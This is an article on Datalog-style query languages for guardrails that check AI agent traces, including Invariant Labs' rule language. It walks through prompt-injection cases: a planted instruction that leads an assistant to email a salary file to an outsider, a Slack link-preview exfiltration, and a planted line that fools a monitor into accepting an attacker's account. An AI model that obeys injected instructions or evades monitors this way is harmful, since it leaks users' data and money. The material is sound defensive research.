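# Datalog-style query languages over agent execution traces

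## Agent runs as databases and violations as queries

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, which are functions for tasks such as reading files, searching the web, sending email or moving money. A trace records the events of one run in order, including messages, tool calls and tool outputs. Some guardrails, the programs that decide whether an agent's actions may go ahead, store the trace as a small database in which each event becomes one or more rows, or facts. The person responsible for the agent writes a query for each forbidden behaviour, and the query returns any violations. If no query returns anything, the run broke none of the rules. The queries use Datalog, a compact rule language from database research, or a close relative of it.

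Treating agent runs as databases and violations as queries draws on four older fields. The language comes from databases, where Datalog began as a recursive query language for relational tables (Krötzsch, *Modern Datalog*, 2025). The practice of keeping permissions in a separate file of rules comes from authorization, the branch of security that settles who may do what. The guardrail language in Invariant Labs' *Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (2024) resembles one such policy language for cloud systems. Checking a trace against a declarative specification is the defining task of runtime monitoring, according to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026). The fourth field is program analysis, where recursive Datalog rules had long been used to follow data through Java software, a problem close to following text from an untrusted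 file through an agent's run.

### Why one call is not enough

Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request naming a tool and its arguments. The surrounding application runs the tool and adds the output to the conversation, and the model then makes another request or gives a final answer. Every action therefore passes through ordinary code before it happens, and that code can record or refuse it. A weakness of this loop is that tool output enters the same conversation as the user's instructions, no matter who wrote that output.

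An attacker can exploit this without access to the agent by writing an instruction into a document that the agent will later read, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a language model only predicts the next token and has no internal boundary between instructions and data, and that a complete fix may never come. The post therefore recommends putting deterministic safeguards outside the model and logging its tool use.

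Take an office assistant that can read files, request approvals and send email. One of its runs has eight events:

| Position | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | The user requests a summary of vendor.txt, to go by email to Dana, a colleague |
| 2 | Call to `read_file` on vendor.txt |
| 3 | Output: the vendor's text, with a planted instruction to send the salary file to pat@outside.example |
| 4 | Call to `read_file` on salaries.csv |
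| 5 | Output: the salary table |
| 6 | Call to `request_approval` for Dana's address, dana@corp.example |
| 7 | Output: "approved" |
| 8 | Candidate call to `send_email`, addressed to pat@outside.example |

Event 8 is a candidate action: the agent has proposed the call and the application has not yet run it.

No single call is alarming. The assistant is meant to read files, it may well write to outsiders every day, and an approval is on record. The trouble is that it read a confidential file and then wrote to an outside address, and that the approval was for one person but the message went to another. A check on event 8 alone has only a tool name and some arguments to examine. It could refuse every outside address, but that would stop legitimate correspondence with outsiders as well as the leak.

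Kekatos and colleagues give a starker example from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, in which two banking runs cannot be told apart by their final call alone. Both runs contain the same three calls: read the inbox, fetch past transactions, and send money. In one, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice and the money goes to an account number that the transaction history lists for that supplier. In the other, the account number appears only in the text of a malicious email.

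*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often history matters. It tested a guard on five Qwen models, of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, doing customer-service tasks. The guard's rules are written in Lean, a proof language, rather than Datalog, but they also check earlier events. Of the 1,702 calls that the guard stopped, 411 lacked a required earlier event or came in the wrong order, mostly because the agent acted before it had authenticated the customer or looked up the record. Two rules stricter than the benchmark's own policy account for 164 of those 411. The stopped calls also included 338 changes that the customer had not confirmed.

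### Datalog from nothing

A fact is one row of a relation. The example run yields these:

```
call(2, read_file, "vendor.txt").
call(4, read_file, "salaries.csv").
call(6, request_approval, "dana@corp.example").
call(8, send_email, "pat@outside.example").
output(3, 2, "vendor text").
output(5, 4, "salary table").
output(7, 6, "approved").
sensitive("salaries.csv").
staff("dana@corp.example").
```

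The first argument of `call` and `output` is the event's position. The second argument of `output` is the position of the call that produced it. The last two facts come from the company, not from the run. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) also uses rules for the policy and facts for what the agent did.

A rule derives new facts from old ones:

```
sensitive_read(P) :- output(P, C, T), call(C, read_file, F), sensitive(F).
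```

In the rule, `:-` means "if" and each comma means "and". The part before `:-` is the head of the rule, and the rest is its body. Capitalised names are variables, which can take any value, but a variable must have the same value everywhere it occurs in the rule. That requirement produces a join, in which `C` ties an output to its call and `F` ties the call to the list of sensitive files. One assignment of values, `P` = 5, `C` = 4 and `F` = "salaries.csv", satisfies the whole body, so the rule yields `sensitive_read(5)`. The vendor file fails the last condition because no fact lists it as sensitive. Krötzsch calls a successful assignment a match, and Invariant Labs similarly describes a violation as an assignment of trace events to a rule's variables that meets every condition.

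An engine can evaluate a set of rules bottom-up by starting from the recorded facts, applying every rule to every match, adding the results to the database and repeating until a round adds nothing new. The database has then reached a fixed point. This process terminates if every variable in a rule's head also occurs in its body, because such rules can only recombine values that are already in the database. The order in which the engine applies the rules does not affect the result. *Datalog*, a chapter of the textbook *Foundations of Databases*, defines the same result without any procedure, as the smallest set of facts that contains the input and makes every rule true.

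The rounds matter most for recursion, where a relation appears in its own definition:

```
tainted(E) :- untrusted(E).
tainted(E) :- depends_on(E, D), tainted(D).
```

Suppose the database also marks event 3 as untrusted and records that event 4 depends on 3, event 5 on 4, and event 8 on 5. The first round yields `tainted(3)`, the second `tainted(4)`, the third `tainted(5)` and the fourth `tainted(8)`; the fifth adds nothing. The same two lines work for a chain of any length. The textbook illustrates the need for recursion with the Paris metro, where a query without recursion can find the stations within some fixed number of stops of Odéon, but not all the stations that a passenger can reach from there. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) use rules of this form for the policies of FORGE, the monitor they present in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*.

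Datalog in its pure form can only conclude things from what is present. Guardrails also need absence, and for that they add negation:

```
outside_send(P, A) :- call(P, send_email, A), not staff(A).
```

The database contains no fact that Pat is an outsider. The condition `not staff(A)` holds because there is no `staff` row for Pat's address and no rule derives one. Treating whatever is missing as false is called the closed-world assumption, and it makes the results depend on a complete trace. If Dana's manager approves an email by telephone, the trace has no approval, and a rule that requires one will report a violation. *VIGIL* (2026), an enforcement system for agent skills, builds the complete set of facts for a run before it evaluates any rule, "which makes absences decisive".

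Kekatos and colleagues had trouble with incomplete records. They wrote five general rules of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval" and applied them to AgentDojo's recorded GPT-4o runs. None of the 6,899 runs contained an approval event, because the user in that benchmark sends only one message. The rules therefore fired on every risky action, flagging 70.1% of the successful attacks and 29.3% of the harmless runs, and a keyword filter on tool names would have done as well.

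Negation also needs some discipline about order. Consider a policy that allows whatever it does not deny and denies whatever it does not allow:

```
allow(P) :- candidate(P), not deny(P).
deny(P) :- candidate(P), not allow(P).
```

For a candidate action at position 8, "allowed, not denied" satisfies both rules, and so does "denied, not allowed". The two outcomes are symmetrical, so the rules and data give no basis for choosing between them. The usual remedy is stratified negation, which requires the engine to finish computing a relation before any rule may use its negation. *Negation in Datalog*, another chapter of the same textbook, states that a set of rules can be stratified if and only if no relation depends on itself through a `not`. This is quick to check, and when several orders of computation are possible, they all give the same answer.

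### Two violation queries by hand

The first query looks for an email to an outsider after a sensitive read. It builds on the two relations already defined:

```
leak(R, S) :- sensitive_read(R), outside_send(S, A), R < S.
```

Engines have the comparison `R < S` built in, and it works like a table of every pair of positions where the first comes before the second. Round one derives `sensitive_read(5)` and `outside_send(8, "pat@outside.example")`. Round two matches `R` = 5 and `S` = 8, checks that 5 comes before 8, and derives `leak(5, 8)`. Round three derives nothing new. `leak(5, 8)` gives the positions of both the read and the email, so a reviewer knows where to look.

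`leak` tests only the order of events, so it would also match a note to a customer about opening hours sent after the same read. Replacing `R < S` with a recursive dependency relation can narrow the query, to the extent that the record distinguishes what influenced the email from what merely came before it.

The other query finds emails to an address that no earlier approval names:

```
approval(A, P) :- output(P, C, "approved"), call(C, request_approval, A).
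cleared(S) :- call(S, send_email, A), approval(A, P), P < S.
unapproved(S) :- call(S, send_email, A), not cleared(S).
```

The engine must finish computing `approval` and `cleared` before it evaluates the last rule. Event 7 is the response to the call at position 6, which gives `approval("dana@corp.example", 7)`. The only email is event 8, so `A` in the rule for `cleared` must be Pat's address, which appears in no approval. `cleared` is therefore empty, and the last rule derives `unapproved(8)`. The separate `cleared` predicate is necessary because, with `not approval(A, P)` directly in the last rule, `P` would occur only under the negation, where nothing limits its values.

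If event 8 had gone to Dana, `cleared(8)` would hold and neither query would return anything. The shared variable `A` requires the approval to match the email's recipient. A looser rule that accepted any earlier approval would have cleared the email to Pat because of event 7.

Kekatos and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of binding on the banking runs. A rule that flags every transfer fired on 44.0% of harmless runs. A rule that flags only transfers to payees who had not appeared in earlier account data fired on 24.0%, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but the pattern held when they pooled 700 such runs across models, where the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

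A programmer could write either check in a few lines of Python with a variable that records approvals, as Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that a declarative language gives the policy a defined meaning and lets it run on a reusable engine, whereas hand-written checks have to be rebuilt for each application and are hard to audit.

### Finished logs and candidate actions

The same rules can be evaluated at two different times. Offline checking evaluates them over the log of a finished run. This suits audits and lets a policy author test a new rule on a thousand old runs before trusting it. If the application had let event 8 through, an offline check would return `leak(5, 8)`, but only after Pat had received the salary table.

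To check before each action, the application holds each proposed call, adds it to the facts as if it were the next event, evaluates the rules, and releases the call only if it appears in no violation. In the example, both queries return nothing at positions 2, 4 and 6, so the assistant can read the salary file. At position 8 both return an answer, so the application does not send the email. This check can use only the proposed call and earlier events. It can require an approval before an email, but it cannot establish that a receipt will follow the email, and for some rules a later event can overturn a verdict.

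A rule's usefulness depends on when it is checked. Among 1,931 successful attacks in the AgentDojo runs, the five general rules of Kekatos and colleagues fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of cases, only at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. On STAC, a collection of attacks that chain harmless-looking calls, 61.5% of the attacks set off a rule only at the last step. A guard that holds the call while the rules are checked can still stop these attacks, but an operator who reads alerts afterwards cannot.

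Blocking a call also changes the rest of the run, because the refused agent tries something else, and a replay cannot capture this. When Sankar and colleagues replayed the logs of unguarded agents, they found at least 33 forbidden calls that had gone through and changed the customer's data. With the guard in place, no forbidden call ran, but the share of tasks the agents completed fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when refusals came without explanation. When refusals named the broken rule and added a hint, completion was 70.9%, which was not significantly different from the unguarded rate.

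## Turning messages, tool calls and outputs into facts

Agent applications usually keep a run as a chat log, so a program has to convert that log into rows before any rule can run. The log is a list in JSON, a text format for nested names and values. Invariant Labs' *Agents and Traces* describes a typical shape, derived from OpenAI's chat format. Each entry has a role, such as user, assistant or tool, and some content. An assistant entry can also contain a list of tool calls, each with an identifier, a function name and arguments. A tool entry holds an output and the identifier of the call that produced it. In the office assistant's log, the proposed email would look like this:

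```
{"id": "c4", "type": "function",
 "function": {"name": "send_email",
              "arguments": {"to": ["pat@outside.example"],
                            "subject": "Salaries",
                            "body": "salary table"}}}
```

A converter goes through the list, gives each event a position and fills six relations:

| Relation | Meaning of a row |
|---|---|
| `event(P, Kind, Source)` | The event at position P, its kind, and who or what produced it |
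| `message(P, Text)` | The text of a message |
| `call(P, Tool)` | The tool that the call names |
| `argument(P, Path, Value)` | One argument of the call at P |
| `output(P, C, Text)` | The output at P, produced by the call at C |
| `before(P, Q)` | The event at P comes before the event at Q |

For the example run the rows are:

```
event(1, message, user).     event(2, call, assistant).
event(3, output, read_file). event(4, call, assistant).
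event(5, output, read_file). event(6, call, assistant).
event(7, output, request_approval).
event(8, call, assistant).   candidate(8).
```

message(1, "Summarise vendor.txt and email it to Dana").

call(2, read_file).          argument(2, "path", "vendor.txt").
call(4, read_file).          argument(4, "path", "salaries.csv").
call(6, request_approval).   argument(6, "recipient", "dana@corp.example").
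call(8, send_email).         argument(8, "to", "pat@outside.example").
                             argument(8, "subject", "Salaries").
                             argument(8, "body", "salary table").

output(3, 2, "vendor text"). output(5, 4, "salary table").
output(7, 6, "approved").

before(P, Q) :- event(P, _, _), event(Q, _, _), P < Q.
```

The underscore stands for any value. The last line yields 28 pairs for eight events, so in practice an engine compares positions directly instead of storing the pairs. The earlier `call` facts could hold only one argument. Arguments now have their own relation, so the condition on an email's recipient becomes `call(S, send_email), argument(S, "to", A)`.

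### Calls, identifiers and nested arguments

The chat log stores each tool call inside an assistant message, which may also contain text. The rows above give the call the message's position and omit the message, which loses nothing when the message has no text. If it has text, the converter needs one event for the text and one for each call. The schema must also specify whether a tool output counts as a message. Invariant's class definitions make an output a kind of message, although the comment beside a sample rule lists only user, system and assistant messages. The schema above stores outputs separately, so a rule that searches `message` for planted instructions would never examine the vendor's text at event 3.

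The link from an output to its call is a join on the identifier:

```
output(P, C, T) :- tool_entry(P, Id, T), call_id(C, Id).
```

Invariant's model marks this identifier as optional. An output without one can't be joined to its call, so `sensitive_read(5)` would not be derived and `leak` would return no answer, even though the salary table had reached the model. If an application reuses identifiers, one output can join to two calls. A converter can avoid both errors by rejecting logs with missing or repeated identifiers.

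Nested arguments cause a less obvious error. The `to` field is a list, and the planted instruction could have asked for an email to Dana and Pat together. The converter would then write two `to` rows for event 8, and the approval query would go wrong: Dana's address matches an approval, so `cleared(8)` holds and the email goes out to both. The remedy is to clear recipients one at a time, including those in the copy fields:

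```
recipient(S, A) :- call(S, send_email), argument(S, "to", A).
recipient(S, A) :- call(S, send_email), argument(S, "cc", A).
recipient(S, A) :- call(S, send_email), argument(S, "bcc", A).
cleared(S, A) :- recipient(S, A), approval(A, P), P < S.
unapproved(S, A) :- recipient(S, A), not cleared(S, A).
```

This version returns `unapproved(8, "pat@outside.example")`. Deeper structures need longer paths, such as `attachments.name`. Leaving list positions out of the path lets one condition match every element, but the facts no longer show which name belongs with which size. A converter can add a column for the position to keep that link while still letting one condition match every element.

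In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured the effect of a wrong argument name in a rule. Their system compiles a written policy into checks on tool calls. One rule for AgentDojo's Slack tasks checked an argument that the guarded tool did not have, so its condition was always false and the rule never fired. Attacks executed in 15 of 105 test cases. A broader condition, covering any argument that names a target, stopped all of them but cut the agent's success rate on harmless Slack tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%.

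### Parallel calls, sub-agents and trimmed contexts

One assistant message can propose several calls, and the tools may finish in any order. InfoQ (2026) describes an example involving Dogwood, an open-source policy language that Amazon uses to control agents' tool calls. An agent requests three transfers of $2,000 before any of them has settled. A spending limit that sums over completed transfers (`output` in the schema above) finds a total of zero each time and allows all three, whereas a limit that sums over requests (`call`) counts the earlier ones. A rule that requires approval should instead check `output`, because a request for approval doesn't show that it was granted. AWS's *Temporal policies* therefore tells developers to wait for an earlier action's response before they issue a request that depends on it.

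Sub-agents, which handle part of a task in a conversation of their own, produce separate logs. If the assistant delegates the email to a sub-agent, a query over only that sub-agent's log will miss the salary read. The converter has to know which logs belong together, put them in one database, and record the source of each event. In AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*, the application supplies a session identifier that groups several tool requests into one history. A new session starts with an empty history, so the history is complete only if the caller can be trusted to keep related requests in one session.

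In long runs, applications often drop old entries from the model's context, or replace them with a summary, to stay within its length limit. A guard that rebuilds its facts from the current context would lose event 5 once the application dropped that entry, and `leak` would stop firing even though the summary might still contain a copy of the salary table. The guard would also lose old approvals and raise false alarms. Building the facts from a separate, append-only log is safer.

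### Three published trace models

Invariant's data model is the closest to the chat log. It represents a trace as a list of messages, tool calls and outputs, whose positions give their order. The arrow operator in its rules works over this list, and Invariant Labs' *Advanced Guardrails* presents the operator as a way to detect flows and the order of operations.

FORGE's model allows several agents to act at once. Each event belongs to the entity that produced it, which may be an agent, a user, a tool or an outside service. FORGE's rules use event facts about calls, outputs and messages, dependency facts that record which earlier events may have influenced a later one, and domain facts such as file classifications and user roles. Palumbo and colleagues order events by their sequence within each entity, and they place the receipt of a message before whatever the receiver does next and each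 call before its output. Events that remain unordered count as concurrent.

FORGE records the edges by wrapping the points where the application calls a model, runs a tool or passes a message between agents. Each wrapper reports which events went in and which came out. At a model call, the reply gets an edge from every message in the history that the model received. At a tool call, the output gets an edge from the event that dispatched the tool and from any messages the tool read. A user's message has no cause inside the system, so by convention FORGE links it to the last message in the user's view of the conversation. Taint can therefore pass through the user, because the recursive rule marks the user's answer as tainted if the assistant's last reply was tainted.

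Palumbo and colleagues call these edges conservative, because an unnecessary edge can only lead to more blocking. That is true of rules that deny an action because of something it depends on. But if a rule allows an action because it depends on an approval, an unnecessary edge can link the action to an unrelated approval and wrongly allow it. Rules also cannot account for dependencies whose edges are missing. FORGE can miss edges when a wrapped function starts concurrent tasks that send their own messages, and the monitor does not observe actions that bypass the wrappers, such as raw network writes.

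Dogwood records tool use but not the conversation. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* defines up to three events for each action. A request event records an authorised call and its inputs, a response event adds the outputs once the tool succeeds, and an error event records a call that a policy denied or a tool that failed. The kind of event therefore depends on the rules in force at the time. For example, if no policy permits the lookup that a transfer rule relies on, the lookup produces an error event instead of the response event the rule needs. This is also why adding or changing a temporal policy ends open sessions. According to AWS, the old history no longer matches the current rules.

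| | Invariant Labs | FORGE | Dogwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation text | Yes | Yes | No, only tool use |
| Link between call and output | Call identifier | Edge in the graph | Both in one response event |
| Order | Place in the list | Partial order from recorded edges | Timestamps within a session |

### A sequence or a graph

For the office assistant, a sequence and FORGE's event graph give the same answers. The model received the whole history before it proposed the email, so event 8 depends on all seven earlier events. A note to a customer about opening hours would depend on the salary table in the same way. The graph records what was in the model's context but not which parts the model used. A narrower query would need finer edges, for instance from the text of an argument back to the output that contained it, but these could miss text that the model paraphrased.

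Rules based on log order and rules based on dependency can give different results when sub-agents have separate contexts. Suppose one sub-agent reads the salary file for a payroll task while another answers a customer's question by email. In the merged log the read comes before the email, so `leak` reports a violation. In the event graph no path leads from the salary file to the email, so a rule that requires dependency does not report one. If the payroll agent had sent the other agent a message between the read and the email, that message would have created the path.

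A dependency between two events also doesn't show that one justifies the other. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording agent runs, separates the two relations because a tool output can influence a decision without supporting it. For example, the approval for Dana is an ancestor of the email to Pat in the graph because it is in the email's history. Only the join on the recipient's address shows that it approves something else. A violation query can therefore use an event graph instead of testing the order of events, but it still needs the shared variables.

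### What recorded runs can support

Kekatos and colleagues tested how well existing agent logs support rules about past events. Besides the AgentDojo runs, they converted 483 attack chains from STAC and 571 labelled records from R-Judge, a benchmark of safe and unsafe agent behaviour, into event streams. The converter classified each tool by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in its name, and recognised approvals the same way. They wrote five approval rules in metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), which can compare data values across time. The rules covered destructive actions, disabling protections, payments, sending data out, and changes to settings or devices.

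The conversion discarded a lot of information. One STAC chain had four calls: a database search, a read, a confirmation and a deletion. The two lookups produced no events, which left an approval followed by a destructive action, so the rule correctly did not fire. In another chain, the only event was an export with no approval before it, and the rule fired. The rules flagged 347 of the 483 STAC chains (71.8%), and the study's own checker and three existing monitoring engines all flagged the same 347.

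The rules raised alarms on 29.3% of AgentDojo's harmless runs, but there were only 123 such runs, so the 95% interval is 22.0% to 37.8%. The rate also varies widely between domains. In banking, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also fired on 79.2% of harmless runs, because harmless banking tasks often involve paying people too. On R-Judge, they flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones. Most of the harm there is in the content of messages, such as bad advice or a private detail, and does not show in the structure of the run.

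Kekatos and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the lack of recorded approvals, not to the logic. Approvals were almost as rare in the other two collections as in AgentDojo, with only six chains in STAC and two records in R-Judge containing one. None of the three collections had timestamps, so the team could test rules with deadlines only on logs it wrote itself. In those logs, the same export passed 12 hours after the user's consent and failed after 48.

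Better extraction would not have helped much. In STAC, a loose search of the users' messages for approving words raised the number of matching chains from 6 to 70, but only three chains had an approval before the harmful step. The control was 1,980 runs of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires the agent to ask before changing anything. In 52.5% of those runs, the user gave explicit permission before the change. The approvals are therefore missing because of how people built the attack collections, and a benchmark could include them by letting the user reply.

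Conversion errors also affected the results. The first list of approval words contained "ack", for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "Slack", so 595 calls to add or remove Slack users counted as approvals and suppressed every later rule in their runs. Correcting this and some similar mismatches raised measured detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. Under other reasonable classifications of the tools, detection ranged from 69.0% to 79.9% and alarms on harmless runs from 26.0% to 43.9%. With a converter this crude, the word lists can affect results more than the rule language does.

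### Facts that an attacker can write

The narrower banking rule in the same study, which flags only payments to new payees, relies on data provenance. The converter listed an account as known if it had appeared earlier in text laid out like an account record, without checking who had written the text. Anyone who can put text where the agent will read it can imitate that layout, and a single planted line made the rule accept the attacker's account in 94.0% of the 403 attacks it had flagged. The equivalent rule for email recipients failed in 99.0% of 203 attacks. The planted line corrupted the monitor's table of facts, so it did not have to fool the model.

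The repair accepts a value only when it comes back in answer to a lookup that the agent itself issued. In the schema above, the link between output and call does this work:

```
known_payee(A, P) :- output(P, C, T), call(C, get_transactions),
                     result(P, "recipient", A).
```

Here `result` stores the fields of a structured output, as `argument` does for a call. With this condition, the same planted lines changed no verdicts, and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same. A benchmark of ordinary runs would rate the weak and repaired rules equal, because they give different results only under attack. Dogwood's typed events allow a similar rule. An AWS example permits a transfer only if an earlier balance lookup returned the same account. Neither rule protects against a compromised lookup tool, and a known payee may still be the wrong one. When Yu and colleagues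 tested NOMOS against attacks on banking tasks, no money went to the attacker's account in 288 cases, but in eight the agent diverted a payment to someone already in the account's history.

Based on these results, Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event carry twelve fields. Seven record the actor, time, session, tool, kind of action, object and recipient. Two more record the state of the system before and after the action, and the last three hold the source, the approval that covers the action and a trust domain. The benchmarks they examined supply the tool and action, and sometimes the object and recipient. An `approval_id` would tie a permission to one action, and `trust_domain` would separate a bank's own records from text written by a stranger. The schema for the office assistant has a source and a position, but no clock time, no state before and after an action, and no trust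 field, so rules about any of these would need new columns.

NOMOS applies a stricter policy to what the agent writes. Its gate, the code that allows or refuses each call, updates its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. If an injected instruction leads the agent to write that the user has approved a transfer, the database does not record an approval. An event graph still needs the agent's messages, since influence passes through them, but it can record that the agent made a statement without accepting the statement as true. Yu and colleagues also cancel a confirmation once the agent has used it, so a second attempt needs a new one.

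When a fact is missing, a rule that forbids an action under some condition lets the action through, while a rule that requires a condition blocks it. NOMOS therefore prefers requirements for anything that involves consent. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the share of state-changing calls that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline policy and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retail policy. Those figures measure the whole gate, including its compiler, which uses a language model to draft rules from the policy and ordinary code to check them. The check found structural faults in 37% of the airline drafts and 13% of the retail drafts. One draft required customers to authenticate before any tool could run, including the two tools that authenticate them.

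All of this assumes that nobody edits the log afterwards. In their survey, Wang and colleagues found few reports of tamper-evident traces.

### Facts that never enter the trace

A complete and accurate trace can still lack the fact needed to decide whether an action broke a policy. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer, David Liu. The folder holds a handbook, a setup guide and a "Team Reference Sheet" containing staffing plans that only HR and management may read. Neither the sheet's name nor the tool's output reveals the restriction. No one has attacked the agent, and the user is entitled to call the tool.

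Wu and Gong built 60 such cases and 60 safe counterparts, and reviewed the resulting 600 runs of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model carried out the forbidden action in 54 to 59 of its 60 risky cases. A filter that examined only content judged 68.8% of the runs correctly. Sentinel, a guard with access to a graph of the organisation's people, documents and groups, judged 93.0% correctly. This is close to a best case, because the graph came with the benchmark and held the attributes that the cases depend on, whereas a real company's directory has stale and missing entries.

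In Datalog the extra knowledge is one more relation:

```
overshare(S, F, A) :- call(S, share_files), argument(S, "paths", F),
                      argument(S, "to", A),
                      audience(F, hr), not member(A, hr).
```

With `audience("team-reference.xlsx", hr)` in the database, the join finds the violation as soon as the agent proposes the call. Without that row, the rule returns nothing, just as `leak` would if the company had left salaries.csv off its list of sensitive files. Requiring a positive clearance for every shared file means that a call is refused when the clearance is missing, but it also refuses many harmless files that nobody has classified.

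In one of Wu and Gong's eight categories, the user types confidential information into the conversation and asks the agent to pass it on. The trace has no file-read event for a query to join with, and a list of restricted files does not help. For these cases, Sentinel compares the outgoing text with fingerprints of confidential material.

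## Invariant Labs' guardrail language

Invariant Labs' rules run directly on the chat log, so rule writers do not have to design relations. Each rule is still a query for violations.

### From a workshop paper to a product

The Swiss university ETH Zurich spun off Invariant Labs in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025). That July the company presented its approach at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2024) opens with an attack on an agent that summarises customer feedback from a spreadsheet and sends the summary only to its own user on Slack. The attacker's feedback contains instructions to include a link whose address encodes the spreadsheet's contents. Slack by default opens every link in a message to show a preview,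 which sends the data to the attacker's server. The team made the attack work on two widely used agent systems, and the providers then fixed the flaw.

The team also ran an existing injection detector on five feedback comments. It flagged a harmless comment that mentioned a token and missed the one with the planted link. The paper therefore proposes restricting the order of actions, regardless of what the text contains. Once the agent has read a Google document or spreadsheet, it may not send a Slack message with link previews turned on.

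Invariant Labs released its rule engine, the analyzer, as open source. The analyzer's manual, *Invariant Agent Stack*, lists Datalog, Python and Rego (the policy language of Open Policy Agent) as models for the guardrail language. Luca Beurer-Kellner, posting as lbeurerkellner in a *Show HN* thread on Hacker News, traced the idea only to Rego.

In April 2025 the company released Guardrails, which applies these rules through a proxy called Gateway. The proxy sits between an agent and its model provider, or between an agent and its MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. A developer can add it by changing the address the agent sends its requests to. On 24 June 2025 Snyk (2025), which sells security tools to software developers, announced that it had bought Invariant Labs.

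### Variables, conditions and patterns

Balunović and colleagues define a rule as a pair (V, C), where V is a set of variables and C is a set of conditions. The rule applies to a trace if some assignment f maps each variable to an event in the trace and makes every condition true:

```
for every c in C:   c(f(v1), f(v2), ..., f(vk)) = 1
```

The analyzer then adds the rule's error message to a list. If the list is still empty after the last rule, the agent counts as secure. The following rule, adapted from one in Invariant Labs' release post for Guardrails, has two variables:

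```
raise "Personal data may reach an outsider" if:
    (doc: ToolOutput) -> (mail: ToolCall)
    any(pii(doc.content))
    mail is tool:send_email({ to: "^(?!.*@corp.example$).*$" })
```

The text after `raise` is the error message, and every line after `if:` is a condition. The first condition declares `doc`, which can be any tool output, and `mail`, which can be any tool call. The arrow requires `doc` to come earlier. `pii` detects personally identifiable information, such as names and phone numbers, and returns a list of what it found. `any` is true if the list isn't empty. The last condition matches calls to `send_email` whose `to` argument fits a regular expression (a text pattern). The `(?!...)` part excludes whatever fits the pattern inside it, so the expression matches every address that does not end in `@corp.example`.

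Variables can also range over items inside an event, which goes beyond the paper's definition. The condition `(addr: str) in mail.function.arguments.to` gives `addr` each recipient in turn, much as the `argument` relation holds one row per recipient. The `:=` operator assigns a computed value to a variable. One rule in the manual uses it to store the sender of an email the agent has just read, then checks that every outgoing email goes to that sender.

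Tool patterns can test an argument against a fixed value, a regular expression, a list of patterns or a category such as `<PHONE_NUMBER>`. The manual is inconsistent about plain quoted strings. Its list of patterns treats them as exact values and marks regular expressions with an `r` prefix, but its first example uses one as a regular expression that matches an email to an attacker. A rule author should therefore test how the engine treats a string such as `"alice@mail.com"`, because a dot in a regular expression matches any character.

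Named predicates let several rules share a condition. The paper defines `is_dangerous(call)` as a call to `execute_code`, and a rule uses it to forbid dangerous calls after the agent has read an email. For more complex tests, a predicate can be an arbitrary Python function.

Invariant Labs supplies ready-made functions of this kind, called detectors, for secrets, prompt injection, toxic content, copyrighted text and sentences similar to a given one. Others read text out of images or parse generated code, so a rule can refuse a program that imports a certain module. Only the matching is deterministic, although the release post describes the rules as a whole that way. `prompt_injection` is a classifier, and `llm` sends a prompt to a language model, GPT-4o by default, at a temperature of 0.2, so the same trace could pass one check and fail the next. The documentation calls classifier-based detection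 a heuristic and recommends combining it with rules on data flow and tool calls.

Following that advice takes more than one rule, because adding a condition to a rule can only narrow it. One of the documentation's introductory rules forbids `send_email` after `get_inbox` if `prompt_injection` flags the inbox. If the detector misses the attack, the rule does not fire, and the defence has the weakness that the 2024 paper's approach was meant to avoid. To combine the two methods, a policy needs a separate rule that does not call the detector.

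### The personal-data rule on the office assistant's run

The same rule in Datalog, using the relations from the office assistant's log, is:

```
personal(P) :- output(P, C, T), pii(T, Kind).
outside(S, A) :- call(S, send_email), argument(S, "to", A),
                 not ends_with(A, "@corp.example").
exposed(P, S) :- personal(P), outside(S, A), P < S.
```

Here the engine calls `pii` and `ends_with` as functions, since Datalog has no operations for inspecting text. Everything else is an ordinary join.

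Balunović and colleagues describe an analyzer that tries every pair of events. The example run has three outputs, at positions 3, 5 and 7, and four calls, at 2, 4, 6 and 8, which makes twelve pairs. The output comes first in six of them. Only event 8 is an email, which leaves the pairs (3, 8), (5, 8) and (7, 8). Event 7 contains only "approved", but event 5 is the salary table, which includes names, so the query returns `exposed(5, 8)`.

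It also returns `exposed(3, 8)`, because the planted instruction in the vendor's text contains Pat's email address and an email address is personal data. The rule would therefore stop an email to Pat even if the agent had never opened the salary file. It would also stop a harmless reply to any vendor whose document ends with a contact address.

In a live run, the application passes the earlier events and the model's next message to a `Monitor` object by calling `monitor.check(past_events, pending_events)`. It runs the tools only if the check raises no error, and it can call the monitor again on the tool outputs before the user sees them. In Invariant Labs' 2024 manual, *Invariant Security Analyzer*, the monitor took a single list with the proposed message already appended. The later version separates past events from calls that the application can still stop. Each check receives the model's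 whole message, so a rule can examine three parallel transfers together before any of them runs.

Gateway, a proxy that sits in front of the model, makes these checks before and after each request. A tool call first appears in the model's reply, so the proxy can stop calls to the application's own functions as well as to remote services. When a message breaks a rule, the application receives an error containing the rule's text. Invariant Labs suggests passing the error back to the agent or asking a person to confirm the action.

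### Order in place of data flow

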